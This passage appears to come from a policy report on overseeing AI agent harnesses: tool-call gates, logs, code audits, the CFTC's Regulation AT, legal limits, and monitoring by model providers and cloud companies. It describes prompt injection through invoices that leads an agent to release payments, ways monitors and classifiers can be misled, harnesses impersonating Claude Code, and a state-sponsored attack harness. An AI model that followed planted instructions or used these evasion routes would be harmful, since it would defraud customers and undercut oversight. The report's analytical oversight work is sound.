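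Nian and colleagues cite Aegis as evidence that such logging is practical. Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and signs a record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis was weakest at recording responsibility, because it captured which component made a call more reliably than it captured the chain of people and agents behind the call.

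All the evidence comes from tools that the researchers built themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not audited a working system from start to finish. The delay is small, and would hardly matter even if independent tests found it to be several times larger. It is much less certain that the logs would support a verdict in a disputed case.

### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

An official has to decide which of this information to collect, and when. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier serves much the same purpose as Estonia's proposed agent code, but can come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, tools, permissions and past incidents. Real-time monitoring examines actions as they happen and can interrupt them. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs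 for later review.

With an identifier, the bank would have known on Tuesday that the drafts came from the bookkeeping agent, but it would have learned nothing about the changes to the agent's harness. A real-time rule against editing supplier records without approval could have held the first edit until someone came back to the office. A log would have prevented nothing, but when an unpaid supplier complained months later, an inspector could have used it to find every altered account.

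Real-time monitoring requires immediate decisions, so Chan and colleagues consider it most suitable for clear rules, such as limits on tools, permissions or spending. It also doesn't require storing the customer's data, which makes it attractive where privacy matters. Logs are better for harm that builds up slowly or involves several agents, and may have to be kept after the agents are gone. More detailed logs are more useful but also more intrusive.

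The bank could keep its own log. Chan and colleagues point out that the operators of tools and services see the requests agents send them, and have their own reasons to record them. The bank's log would give an inspector evidence independent of the harness developer's log. This would be especially useful for the freelance designer's private script, since nobody else is likely to record what it does. Even if the bank turned away agents without identifiers, an agent could still use its website as a person would. Chan and colleagues also warn that such refusals could push people towards a few certified companies, whose agents might not suit them.

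### Whether monitoring can keep up

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring is enough. Agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. Some of their work, such as running an online shop, involves decisions that are hard to judge even with full information. They may also do things nobody expected. Kolt cites other legal scholars who argue that it makes little sense to rely on people to check systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they could fail in the same ways. Kolt adds that monitoring finds problems but does not prevent them.

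Speed is the easiest of these objections to answer, because ordinary code can do much of the checking. Nian and colleagues say a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so a check that takes 8.3 milliseconds is more than a hundred times faster. A developer can also make every tool call wait for the check, however many agents are running. Monitoring then does prevent harm, because the harness carries out only the calls that pass. Kolt's remark applies better to a supervisor who reads reports afterwards than to a program that checks an agent's calls before they reach the bank.

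The opacity of the model matters less for some rules than for others. To enforce a rule that changes to suppliers need approval, a program only has to read the tool call and check for the approval, without understanding why the agent wanted the change. But it cannot determine whether the agent was wise to pay one supplier early and another late. Kolt is right about decisions of that kind, and faster logging would not help.

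Human attention is also limited. If each of the 2,000 customers' agents made 100 tool calls a week, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would produce 2,400 mistaken alerts a week for a company of five people. The staff would soon start approving everything. The company could reduce the number of alerts by checking only serious actions, such as editing a supplier or releasing money. It could also have another model sort the alerts, but a hidden instruction in an invoice might mislead that model too if it read the same text.

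Kolt notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which is harder to arrange with human agents, and points to Chan and colleagues' three measures for improving visibility. An inspector with such records would start with the runs in which the declared, logged and observed configurations disagreed, rather than try to watch 2,000 customers' agents at work. The inspector would also check a random sample of the other runs, because a faulty release can match its own records perfectly.

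## Auditing source code

The bookkeeping company's register entry states that its harness blocks every approval of a payment. Run records and hashes could show which version was running when a customer lost money, but not whether that version does what the company claims. In a code audit, someone other than the developer examines the harness's source code and behaviour to find this out. What the auditor can establish depends on how much the company has to reveal.

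### Five levels of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal about the rule against approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Design descriptions, the tool list and the company's own test results | Whether the company's papers agree with each other and with the register |
| Test copy | A working agent with invented customers and an imitation bank | Whether the agent releases money in the situations the auditor tries |
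| Supervised reading | The source code, on the company's computer, with an engineer present | How the harness enforces the rule, including in situations nobody has tried |
| Stored copy | Every past release, in an archive that the regulator may open | Which rule applied on the day of a loss, even thirty releases later |
| Continuous access | A live connection to the code and settings | Which release broke the rule, soon after it appears |

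The levels run from least to most intrusive, but a higher level does not replace a lower one. An auditor who only reads the code can miss a fault that appears when the bank replies slowly, while testing a copy without reading the code can miss a route that nobody thought to try. Together, a test copy and supervised reading provide most of what an audit of a single release needs.

The last two levels matter because the product keeps changing. The company could hold the archive itself, as long as it could not secretly delete anything. Continuous access is much harder to justify. A regulator would receive about fifty releases a year from the bookkeeping company alone and would read few of them. A thief who broke into the regulator's system could also see every company's code.

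### An audit of the bookkeeping agent

Suppose an auditor has two weeks, supervised access to one release and a test copy. The auditor must first turn the company's claim into a rule precise enough to test: no tool call may cause the bank to release money, whatever text the model produces. The rule refers to what happens at the bank because a tool's name may not reveal everything the tool does.

The auditor starts with the permission rules and finds the code that every tool call should pass through. This code compares the tool's name with a list of forbidden names, which includes "approve payment". The auditor checks that no call, such as a retry after a lost connection, bypasses this code, and that the harness refuses the call if the check crashes.

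Settings need the same attention, because two that are harmless alone can together disable a protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes Claude's review of 25 projects. In one, two settings together made a server accept connections from anyone, although its administrators had configured it to require a certificate. The conflict had existed for 21 years. If the bookkeeping harness has twelve on-off settings, there are 4,096 (2^12) combinations. A program can quickly try a forbidden call under every combination, because the permission check is ordinary code that runs without the model.

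The auditor next reads the tool definitions, both the code behind each tool and the description that the model receives. The tool for drafting a payment fills in a form for the bank. In March, a programmer added an optional field to the tool for a customer who was tired of approving small bills. If the model sets that field to "yes", the bank releases the money at once. The permission check allows the call because the tool is named "draft payment". Nobody at the company has noticed that this makes its claim false.

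Updates can make an audit's findings outdated, so the auditor asks who can publish a release and whether a second person must approve changes to the permission rules. In a company of five, one stolen password might be enough to send altered software to 2,000 customers. The auditor also checks whether the harness downloads new code when it starts, and whether customers run the same code the auditor is reading, which attestation could confirm.

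The log records the tool and the amount but not the optional field, so a payment that the agent released looks the same as one it drafted. The auditor also disables the log during a run to see whether the agent continues without it.

Finally, the auditor runs the whole agent on 300 invoices, each with a hidden instruction to release the payment immediately. Suppose the model obeys six times. The company could respond by adding a sentence to the standing instructions that tells the model never to use the field. If the agent then passed all 300 tests, the calculation used earlier for replayed model outputs would give:

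*p = 1 − 0.01^(1/300) ≈ 1.5%*

The auditor could be 99% confident that the agent would obey at most about 15 in every 1,000 such invoices. That is poor protection against a thief who can send 1,000 invoices or write a more persuasive one. Removing the field from the tool would stop this kind of release no matter what the invoice said.

The auditor should check the repair too. When Claude reported that strangers could reach some experimental code in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, the maintainers moved a security check earlier. Claude then found that the new version was still inadequate in two ways, and the maintainers had to change it again.

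### What the code cannot predict

The auditor could not have learned from the source code that the model would obey six times out of 300. In ordinary software, an auditor can follow each branch and see what leads to it. The central branch in a harness carries out whatever tool call the model returns, if the rules allow it. That call depends on parameters stored on the provider's machines, on the text of a customer's invoice and usually on chance. The provider may also change the model while the harness stays the same.

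Reading the code therefore shows an auditor what a harness will block, but reveals little about what the agent will do. How much those blocks limit the agent depends on its tools. The bookkeeping agent has a few narrow tools, so an auditor can list everything it could do to a customer's money. An auditor can't practically make such a list for a command-line harness such as mini-SWE-agent, and would learn more by examining the restrictions on the machine that runs it.

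### How much of the work AI can do

The optional field is a logic bug, meaning that the software runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of 21 known bugs in database, image and compression software by reviewing the code as an agent, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code should obey. This is a good reason to make developers state the rules their code should follow before an audit.

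The models are improving quickly. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of the improvement, because the later models could recall most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. But Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

AI can also prove that software has a particular property. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The two companies started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to try to crash it. For each test, they turned "this does not crash" into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof, and a separate program called Rocq checked it.

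According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. They apply to every input under 64 megabytes, which no amount of testing could cover. For comparison, experts spent years proving that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires.

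The proofs leave out much that matters for a harness. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one family of processors (RISC-V), with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux in place of the real system. A harness waits for replies from a model and a bank, and may run many jobs at once. The property is also so narrow that a harness could satisfy it by sending a customer's money to a thief and then exiting normally.

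*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example closer to harnesses, in which the head of Claude Code asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's agent framework, in a formal language. The exercise led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, welcome it as a way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about the AI's description of the code may not hold for the code itself. In one benchmark they cite, such descriptions scored near 100% on grammar and about 46% on matching the real software.

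The statement to be proved can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). An AI system translated the claim into formal language and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise was never true, which made the false claim provable. The bookkeeping company could make a similar mistake by proving that its harness never runs the tool called "approve payment", since this was also true of the faulty release.

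People also have to sort the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic's bug-finding project. Of the 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities. By October the project had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic's staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them. With AI, an auditor can realistically examine every release of a small company's product, but still has to choose the right rule and decide which reports are true.

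### Who carries out the audit

If the bookkeeping company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable verdict, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors and for a body that can withdraw their accreditation. Most of this would suit harness developers too, although a specialist who audits small companies may need many clients from one industry to earn a living.

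Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. The two-week audit above would be near the bottom of this scale because it would depend on an engineer showing the auditor the right code.

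An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of them stops holding. A finding about the bookkeeping agent could lapse when the company changes the permission check, adds a tool or switches models. Someone would have to notice which releases affected those conditions, as with updates to a register entry.

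Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this requirement as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

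The Act does not cover the bookkeeping company, which trains no models, and the Act's audits would not necessarily involve reading a harness. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check whether companies follow their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. A similar audit of harness developers would expose a false claim about approvals, but a company could pass by promising very little. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also compare a company's practices with regulations and the best practice in its industry.

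### Regulation Automated Trading

The closest precedent for a government demand to see this kind of code comes from the US futures markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on the future prices of things like oil and wheat. By 2014, automated systems took part in over 60% of trading, and some of the largest automated traders were not registered with the markets' regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) proposed registering firms that traded their own money by algorithm through a direct electronic connection to an exchange. It also proposed controls on orders at three points, from the trading firm to the exchange.

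The most controversial part concerned source code. Each firm would have had to keep an archive of its code showing who had changed it, when and why. Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected the archive, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*. At the time, the government needed a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge before a judge. The commissioners approved the proposal unanimously, but one of them, Christopher Giancarlo, said he knew of no other industry where the government had "such easy access to a firm's intellectual property", as DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) reported.

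The CFTC received 54 comment letters. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, called the code provisions the most important part of the proposal, arguing that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. An association of hedge funds accepted a duty to preserve code but objected to a "repository". Many others feared leaks, and some argued that the plan was unconstitutional. One commenter asked whether Microsoft would have to open the code of Excel if a trader built an algorithm in a spreadsheet. After a public meeting in June 2016, the CFTC received 19 more letters, all expressing concern.

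The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) answered many of these points. It said the regulator had never wanted firms to hand over their code routinely. But under the first version, CFTC staff could have asked for code without a vote of the commissioners, as Cadwalader (2016) pointed out, so the firms' fears were reasonable. The revision required a subpoena or a "special call", either of which needed the commissioners' approval. Firms would keep their code, change records and activity logs for five years. The definition of source code included settings but excluded programs such as Excel.

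The revision also dealt with code that trading firms had bought and could not see. A firm could get a certificate of compliance from its supplier, check that the certificate was accurate, and repeat both steps after each material change. The firm would still have been responsible if the supplier refused to produce the code. A new threshold of 20,000 contracts a day reduced the number of firms covered to about 120, although some commenters had expected thousands.

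The commissioners approved the revision for comment by two votes to one. According to FIA (2016), the futures industry's association, Giancarlo argued that a subpoena balances the owner's rights against the government's power. The chairman, Timothy Massad, replied that reading a firm's records took nothing from it, because the firm could go on trading. Giancarlo also wanted the rule itself to require officials to read code on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection. The CFTC had mentioned both options in its explanation, but the binding text guaranteed neither.

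Commenters sent another 27 letters, complaining of rigid rules, overlapping controls and costs that exceeded the benefits. The commission's political balance then changed, and a new commissioner, Brian Quintenz, declared the source-code plan "D-E-A-D", according to Finextra. In June 2020 the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020) withdrew both versions. It rejected the new registration duty, access to code without a subpoena and detailed rules about which controls firms must use. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* describes the replacement, broad principles that applied only to the exchanges, which would have to screen electronic orders and report serious disruptions.

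The plan failed because the industry opposed it and the regulator changed its mind. No court had ruled against it, so the case is better evidence about the politics of code access than about whether such access is legal.

### Which of the traders' objections carry over

The traders' fear of leaks was partly specific to trading. A rival who read a trading firm's code might predict its next orders and profit from them. Someone who learned that the bookkeeping agent handles the oldest invoice first could not profit in that way, although a competitor might copy the agent's instructions. The CFTC also took into account that the firms it wanted to register held no customer funds. That argument would apply to the freelance designer and her script, but it is much weaker for a company whose product prepares payments from 2,000 customers' accounts.

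Quintenz objected that the rule would have covered anyone who used a simple automatic order to sell when a price fell. The same objection to scope applies fully to the broad functional definition of a harness, but the two limits suggested earlier (serious powers and supply to other people) would answer most of it.

Code from other firms creates a different problem for harness developers. Anyone can read the bookkeeping company's open-source framework, but the company cannot see inside the rented model or the outside service that looks up suppliers. The CFTC's certificates would help with the service, although a small customer may have little power to demand a certificate from a large provider.

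Several commenters said that officials would not understand the code, or that code alone would not explain what a trading system had done. AI review has considerably weakened the first objection, but the second is even stronger for agents, because the model makes many of the decisions. The CFTC's answer was to require firms to keep any logs they already produced. A rule for harnesses would have to specify what the logs must contain, or it would reward developers who logged nothing.

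Crowell & Moring, a law firm, complained that the special call gave companies no way to dispute a demand. An official could easily address that objection by letting a developer challenge the demand before a judge and requiring it to preserve the code until the judge rules.

### Legal limits

A harness's code and instructions can be trade secrets if the developer keeps them confidential. Trade secret status restricts what officials may do with them, but generally does not prevent a regulator from asking to see them. US officials who disclose a trade secret without authority can face fines, dismissal and prison. Crowell & Moring argue that these penalties do not keep hackers out, and cite the thefts of data from the US government's personnel office in 2014 and 2015. The best answer is for the regulator to read the material under supervision without keeping a copy that could be stolen. Brundage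 and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms.

American developers might also argue that code is speech. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted putting the software on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code was expression and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained him from publishing it. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the constitution protects source code as speech, but added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what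 the code does.

Both cases were about permission to publish. Auditing a product already on sale doesn't stop its developer from publishing, so these rulings are a weak objection to such an audit. They would be a much stronger objection to a law that stopped volunteers from posting an open-source harness until an auditor approved it. A developer could also argue that having to hand over code is compelled speech, but governments routinely require businesses to produce records, and a confidential inspection is closer to producing records than to making a public statement.

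Trade agreements contain a more specific restriction. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each government from demanding source code owned by someone from another member country as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. It makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they guard against unauthorised disclosure. If the bookkeeping company were Canadian, US officials could probably read its code after a customer's loss. They would have more trouble requiring the company to deposit the code for every release before selling it in the United States. Whether they could require a routine annual audit might depend on how broadly a trade panel read the word "specific".

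The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a similar ban without such a clear exception for regulators. The ban applies only to mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a ban in talks at the World Trade Organization, to keep room to regulate technology companies at home.

The EU's AI Act explicitly lets the national authorities that supervise products see source code, but only for high-risk systems. An authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must first have exhausted the tests and checks it can make with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Officials must keep the code confidential. These conditions address most of the complaints that traders made in the United States. The power doesn't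 cover the bookkeeping agent, which is not high-risk.

The EU's sequence is also slow for software that changes every week. The company might publish ten more releases before an authority had finished with the documents and the tests. The authority would need to order the company at the outset to preserve the suspect release, its settings and its logs, so that it could read the code later if the tests were inconclusive.

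## Monitoring through model providers and cloud companies

A model provider can keep up with the bookkeeping company's weekly releases, because every release has to send its requests to the provider's machines. There are also few providers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier firms at five to ten, while The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw alone. A regulator could get to know ten companies well. Those companies already hold billing records, and they can cut off a customer without going to court.

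### What the provider sees

The bookkeeping agent's provider could learn a good deal from the requests it receives:

| Information | What the provider learns | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The bookkeeping company pays for the requests | Which of the 2,000 customers a request is for |
| Prompts | The standing instructions, the customer's request and the history of the run | Whether any code enforces those instructions |
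| Tool definitions | The name, description and inputs of each tool | The code behind the tool |
| Returned results | The text of each invoice and the bank's replies | Whether the results are accurate or complete |
| Volume | The number, size and timing of requests | Why the agent is busy |

If the harness refuses a tool call on the company's own machines, the provider finds out only if the harness reports the refusal to the model. The provider also cannot see requests sent to other providers, so if a harness sent easy invoices to one provider's model and difficult ones to another's, each provider would see only some of the invoices.

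Tool definitions are probably the most useful of these for an overseer. In the audit example, a programmer added an optional field that let the payment-drafting tool also release the money. From then on, every request the harness sent to the provider would have included a description of that field. A program that compared each week's tool list with the last could have spotted the change without reading any invoices. The provider would also need the company's register entry to know that the field contradicted a promise. A dishonest developer could still defeat the check with a bland description.

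How much the provider knows about the harness developer depends on who holds the account. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page tells developers who build products on Claude to use API keys, secret codes that identify the account to bill. Anthropic therefore has a business relationship with, for example, a company that builds a bookkeeping product on Claude. Someone who downloads a free harness such as OpenClaw connects their own account, so the provider knows the user and may never deal with the harness's author.

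### Anthropic's restrictions on other companies' harnesses

In 2026 Anthropic tried to control which harnesses its subscribers used. It sells individual subscriptions for a fixed monthly fee and access through its API (the connection that other programs use) at a price per token. Some harnesses, including OpenCode, logged in with a user's subscription and identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. For heavy users, this was much cheaper than paying API prices. VentureBeat quotes one who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at those prices, when the top subscription cost $200.

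In January, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against this kind of impersonation, and the outside harnesses stopped connecting. Its abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake. By 10 January, Anthropic had lifted all such bans it knew of, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). An Anthropic employee said the outside harnesses produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made faults hard to trace. A developer had already posted a patch that he expected to restore access for a while.

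Under a stricter rule that took effect on 4 April, subscribers could no longer use their plan's allowance to run OpenClaw. Anthropic said it would extend the rule to all outside harnesses. Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid for extra usage or supplied an API key. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee, but some users reported costs 10 to 50 times higher than before.

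Anthropic later changed the rule. In May it announced separate monthly credits for outside harnesses, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reported. The credits were due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused the change that day and told subscribers in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that outside apps still drew on their ordinary limits. Anthropic still reserves the right to charge separately for outside tools and prohibits any that misstate their identity, according to its *Log in to your Claude account* page.

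Anthropic had a fairly simple check to make, whether a program that called itself Claude Code really was Claude Code, and it still made mistakes. It banned innocent customers, while others looked for ways round the block. Another error affected users of Claude Code itself. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, describes a customer whom Anthropic billed incorrectly, and quotes an employee who blamed a bug in the detection of third-party harnesses and promised refunds. A developer also found that the word "OpenClaw" in a recent code change could make Claude Code refuse a request or charge extra. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from these cases because they don't know how many harnesses Anthropic identified correctly, but the mistakes are a reason not to let software ban accounts without a person's review.

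Even with perfect recognition, Anthropic would have learned only the harness's name. A provider could match an accurate name to an entry in an official register, but it could not tell from the name whether the harness's current permission rules work.

Cost explains most of Anthropic's behaviour. The Next Web puts a full day of autonomous work in OpenClaw at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges, depending on the tasks. Outside harnesses also made poor use of Anthropic's cache, which saves computing by reusing text the model has already processed. Anthropic left the paid routes open, which suggests that it didn't want to keep OpenClaw off Claude altogether. Rivalry is harder to rule out as a motive. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February, and the April rule exempted Anthropic's own Claude Code. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking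 out open source.

Both motives lead a provider to look for harnesses that cost it money or compete with it. The bookkeeping company pays the full API price and doesn't compete with its provider. The provider therefore has no commercial reason to ask whether the company's agent can approve payments, so a law would have to require it to ask.

Restrictions can also drive users away. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst at the research firm describes receiving Anthropic's email about the April rule and facing charges of $25 to $50 a day. The analyst redirected the agent's requests to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, through a service called OpenRouter, and cut the cost roughly twentyfold. The analyst kept using the same harness, but Anthropic could no longer see what the agent was doing.

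### What Anthropic detected in the espionage campaign

The best evidence that a provider can catch a dangerous harness comes from the attack system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic detected the system in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after the detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published the report in November.

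Individual requests had looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic could connect them because they all passed through its systems. A register or code audit would have had less chance of detecting the activity, because the group would never have registered its harness or shown anyone the code.

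However, Anthropic detected the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It does not say when the campaign began, so we can't tell from its account how long the group went unnoticed. It could also see only the group's use of Claude, not any work the group did with other models. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its defences work, but it admitted to successful intrusions that it could have left out, which makes the main story more believable.

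Anthropic afterwards improved its classifiers, which sort requests by their likely purpose, and began prototyping systems that would give earlier warning. Detection seems to have become routine since then. Malpedia, an index of cyber threat research, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 of Anthropic's labels for threat groups.

### Three measures for cloud companies

Some customers rent Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Others rent bare machines from a cloud company and load their own model, so no model provider is involved. Goemans and colleagues consider what the cloud company could monitor. They focus mainly on models that become more capable by doing more computing on each problem, but the measures would also affect harnesses, because a harness often controls how long the model keeps working.

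The simplest measure is for model providers and cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. This would give officials a name for each account and make it harder for a banned customer to return. On its own, it would catch little, because a state-sponsored group can set up a respectable-looking company. The bookkeeping company would also pass an identity check whether or not its permission rules worked. Goemans and colleagues also cite a think tank's objection that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with other rules, including those on privacy.

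For content checks, software would scan the activity of a targeted group of customers. It would keep and inspect particular logs only when it found strong signs of a specific misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. These checks are most practical where the cloud company runs the model as a ready-made service. If a customer rents bare machines, the cloud company may need better technology to check the work without exposing it. Goemans and colleagues doubt that checks on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable.

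The third measure looks for unusual patterns of computing rather than examining content. It could work for misuse that needs a lot of computing, such as searching software for weaknesses. But this requires heavy use to be rare among honest customers, and OpenClaw suggests that it isn't. An agent that manages someone's calendar and answers messages all day can produce a very large bill. The measure would also be useless against a forged invoice, which takes no more computing than a real one.

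Goemans and colleagues think the measures look most promising in combination. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom are planning attacks. Its content check flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Computing use spikes for 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the other flagged customers.

| When the company opens a customer's logs | Attackers | Innocent customers | Share who are attackers |
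|---|---|---|---|
| The content check flags them | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The content check flags them and their computing spikes | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| The same, but half the innocent customers flagged are security testers whose computing always spikes | 72 | 505 | 12% |
| The same, but the company has verified the testers and leaves them out | 72 | 5 | 94% |

The results in the second row look excellent because they were calculated on the assumption that the two signals are unrelated among innocent customers. That assumption is wrong for security testers, whose work resembles an attack and also needs a lot of computing. Identity checks fix most of this problem, but only until attackers learn to pass as testers.

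### The privacy objection

If each of the bookkeeping company's customers handled 50 invoices a week, the company's model provider would receive 100,000 invoices weekly. They would contain suppliers' names and bank details, and occasionally something more sensitive, such as a patient's name on a clinic's bill. The suppliers and patients did not choose the agent or the provider, and most would not know about either. Because the harness repeats the history of a run in each prompt, a full log could contain the same invoice many times. In the espionage campaign, Claude processed data stolen from the victims, so a complete log would have included another copy of that data.

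The wiretap law on such logs was written for situations in which an outsider listens to two parties communicating. US federal law generally permits interception if one party consents, while California and some other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The bookkeeping company's customer can consent for itself but not for a supplier. A court might decide that reading an invoice already in an inbox isn't interception, because the invoice has arrived. That argument would be harder to make for an agent that listens to a telephone call and sends the words to a model as people speak.

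Another US law, from 1986, limits when companies that carry or store the public's communications may give the contents to the government. It does not mention AI models, and it does not fit model providers neatly, because they both receive the message and produce the reply. A rule requiring reports of suspicious prompts would need to settle whether this law covers model providers.

Under European data protection law, an organisation's duties depend heavily on whether it decides why personal data is used. Normally the customer decides, and the bookkeeping company and the model provider follow its instructions. A provider that searches the invoices for misuse arguably has its own purpose. It would then need its own legal basis, and in principle it would have to inform the people whose data it searched. The law makes an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort. The exception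 probably covers 100,000 invoices a week, but the suppliers would still not know about the search.

Monitoring would also give more power to companies that already have a lot of it. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. That August it revoked OpenAI's access, and in January 2026 staff at xAI, another rival, could no longer use Claude through Cursor. A duty to inspect prompts would give a provider a lawful reason to study the products of customers it might later compete with. The duty would also help a government that wanted to find out what its critics were working on, because the government would need to pressure only a few companies.

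A mistaken ban could also do great damage. Anthropic's terms allow it to enforce its rules on logins without prior notice. If a faulty filter banned the bookkeeping company on the day wages were due, 2,000 businesses would lose their agent at once.

### Whether safeguards would answer it

One response is a law forbidding providers to use information gathered for safety when they set prices, design products or deal with competitors. Customers would struggle to check compliance, because the signals that reveal a dangerous harness can also reveal an expensive or competing one. The provider could keep a tamper-evident record of who opened which log and why, and let an outside auditor read it. That would probably deter an ordinary employee from misusing the logs, but it would not stop a court or government from demanding logs that the provider already held.

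If providers keep logs only briefly, there is less for anyone to demand. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, so deleting logs after 30 days would leave time for a similar one, although evidence from the start of a long campaign might already be gone. A month is too short for the supplier who discovers an altered account number six months later. In that case, the bookkeeping company's own run records, which need not contain the invoices, would be a better source. Some organisations have arranged for Anthropic to retain no data from their use of Claude Code. A provider could still check those requests as they arrived, but an inspector would have nothing to read afterwards.

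Under triggered inspection, software checks the traffic and a person reads a log only after an alert. Far fewer people see a supplier's invoice, but the software still processes it. How much privacy remains depends on the error rate, as the invented example shows, and on who chooses the triggers. A list of triggers that begins with pathogens and attacks on power stations could later include tax evasion or planning a protest. A legislature could fix the list in law, require a second person to approve each inspection, and make the provider tell the customer afterwards unless a judge allowed a delay.

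Confidential computing could protect the data even from the company that owns the machine. The classifier could read the invoices inside the protected area of a trusted execution environment, as described earlier, and send out only an alert. Customers could verify that it was the approved classifier and that it could not copy the text elsewhere. But the same technology lets a customer hide its work from the cloud company, so it helps an overseer only if the classifier runs inside the protected area too. And if an alert leads a person to open the log, that person still sees the supplier's data.

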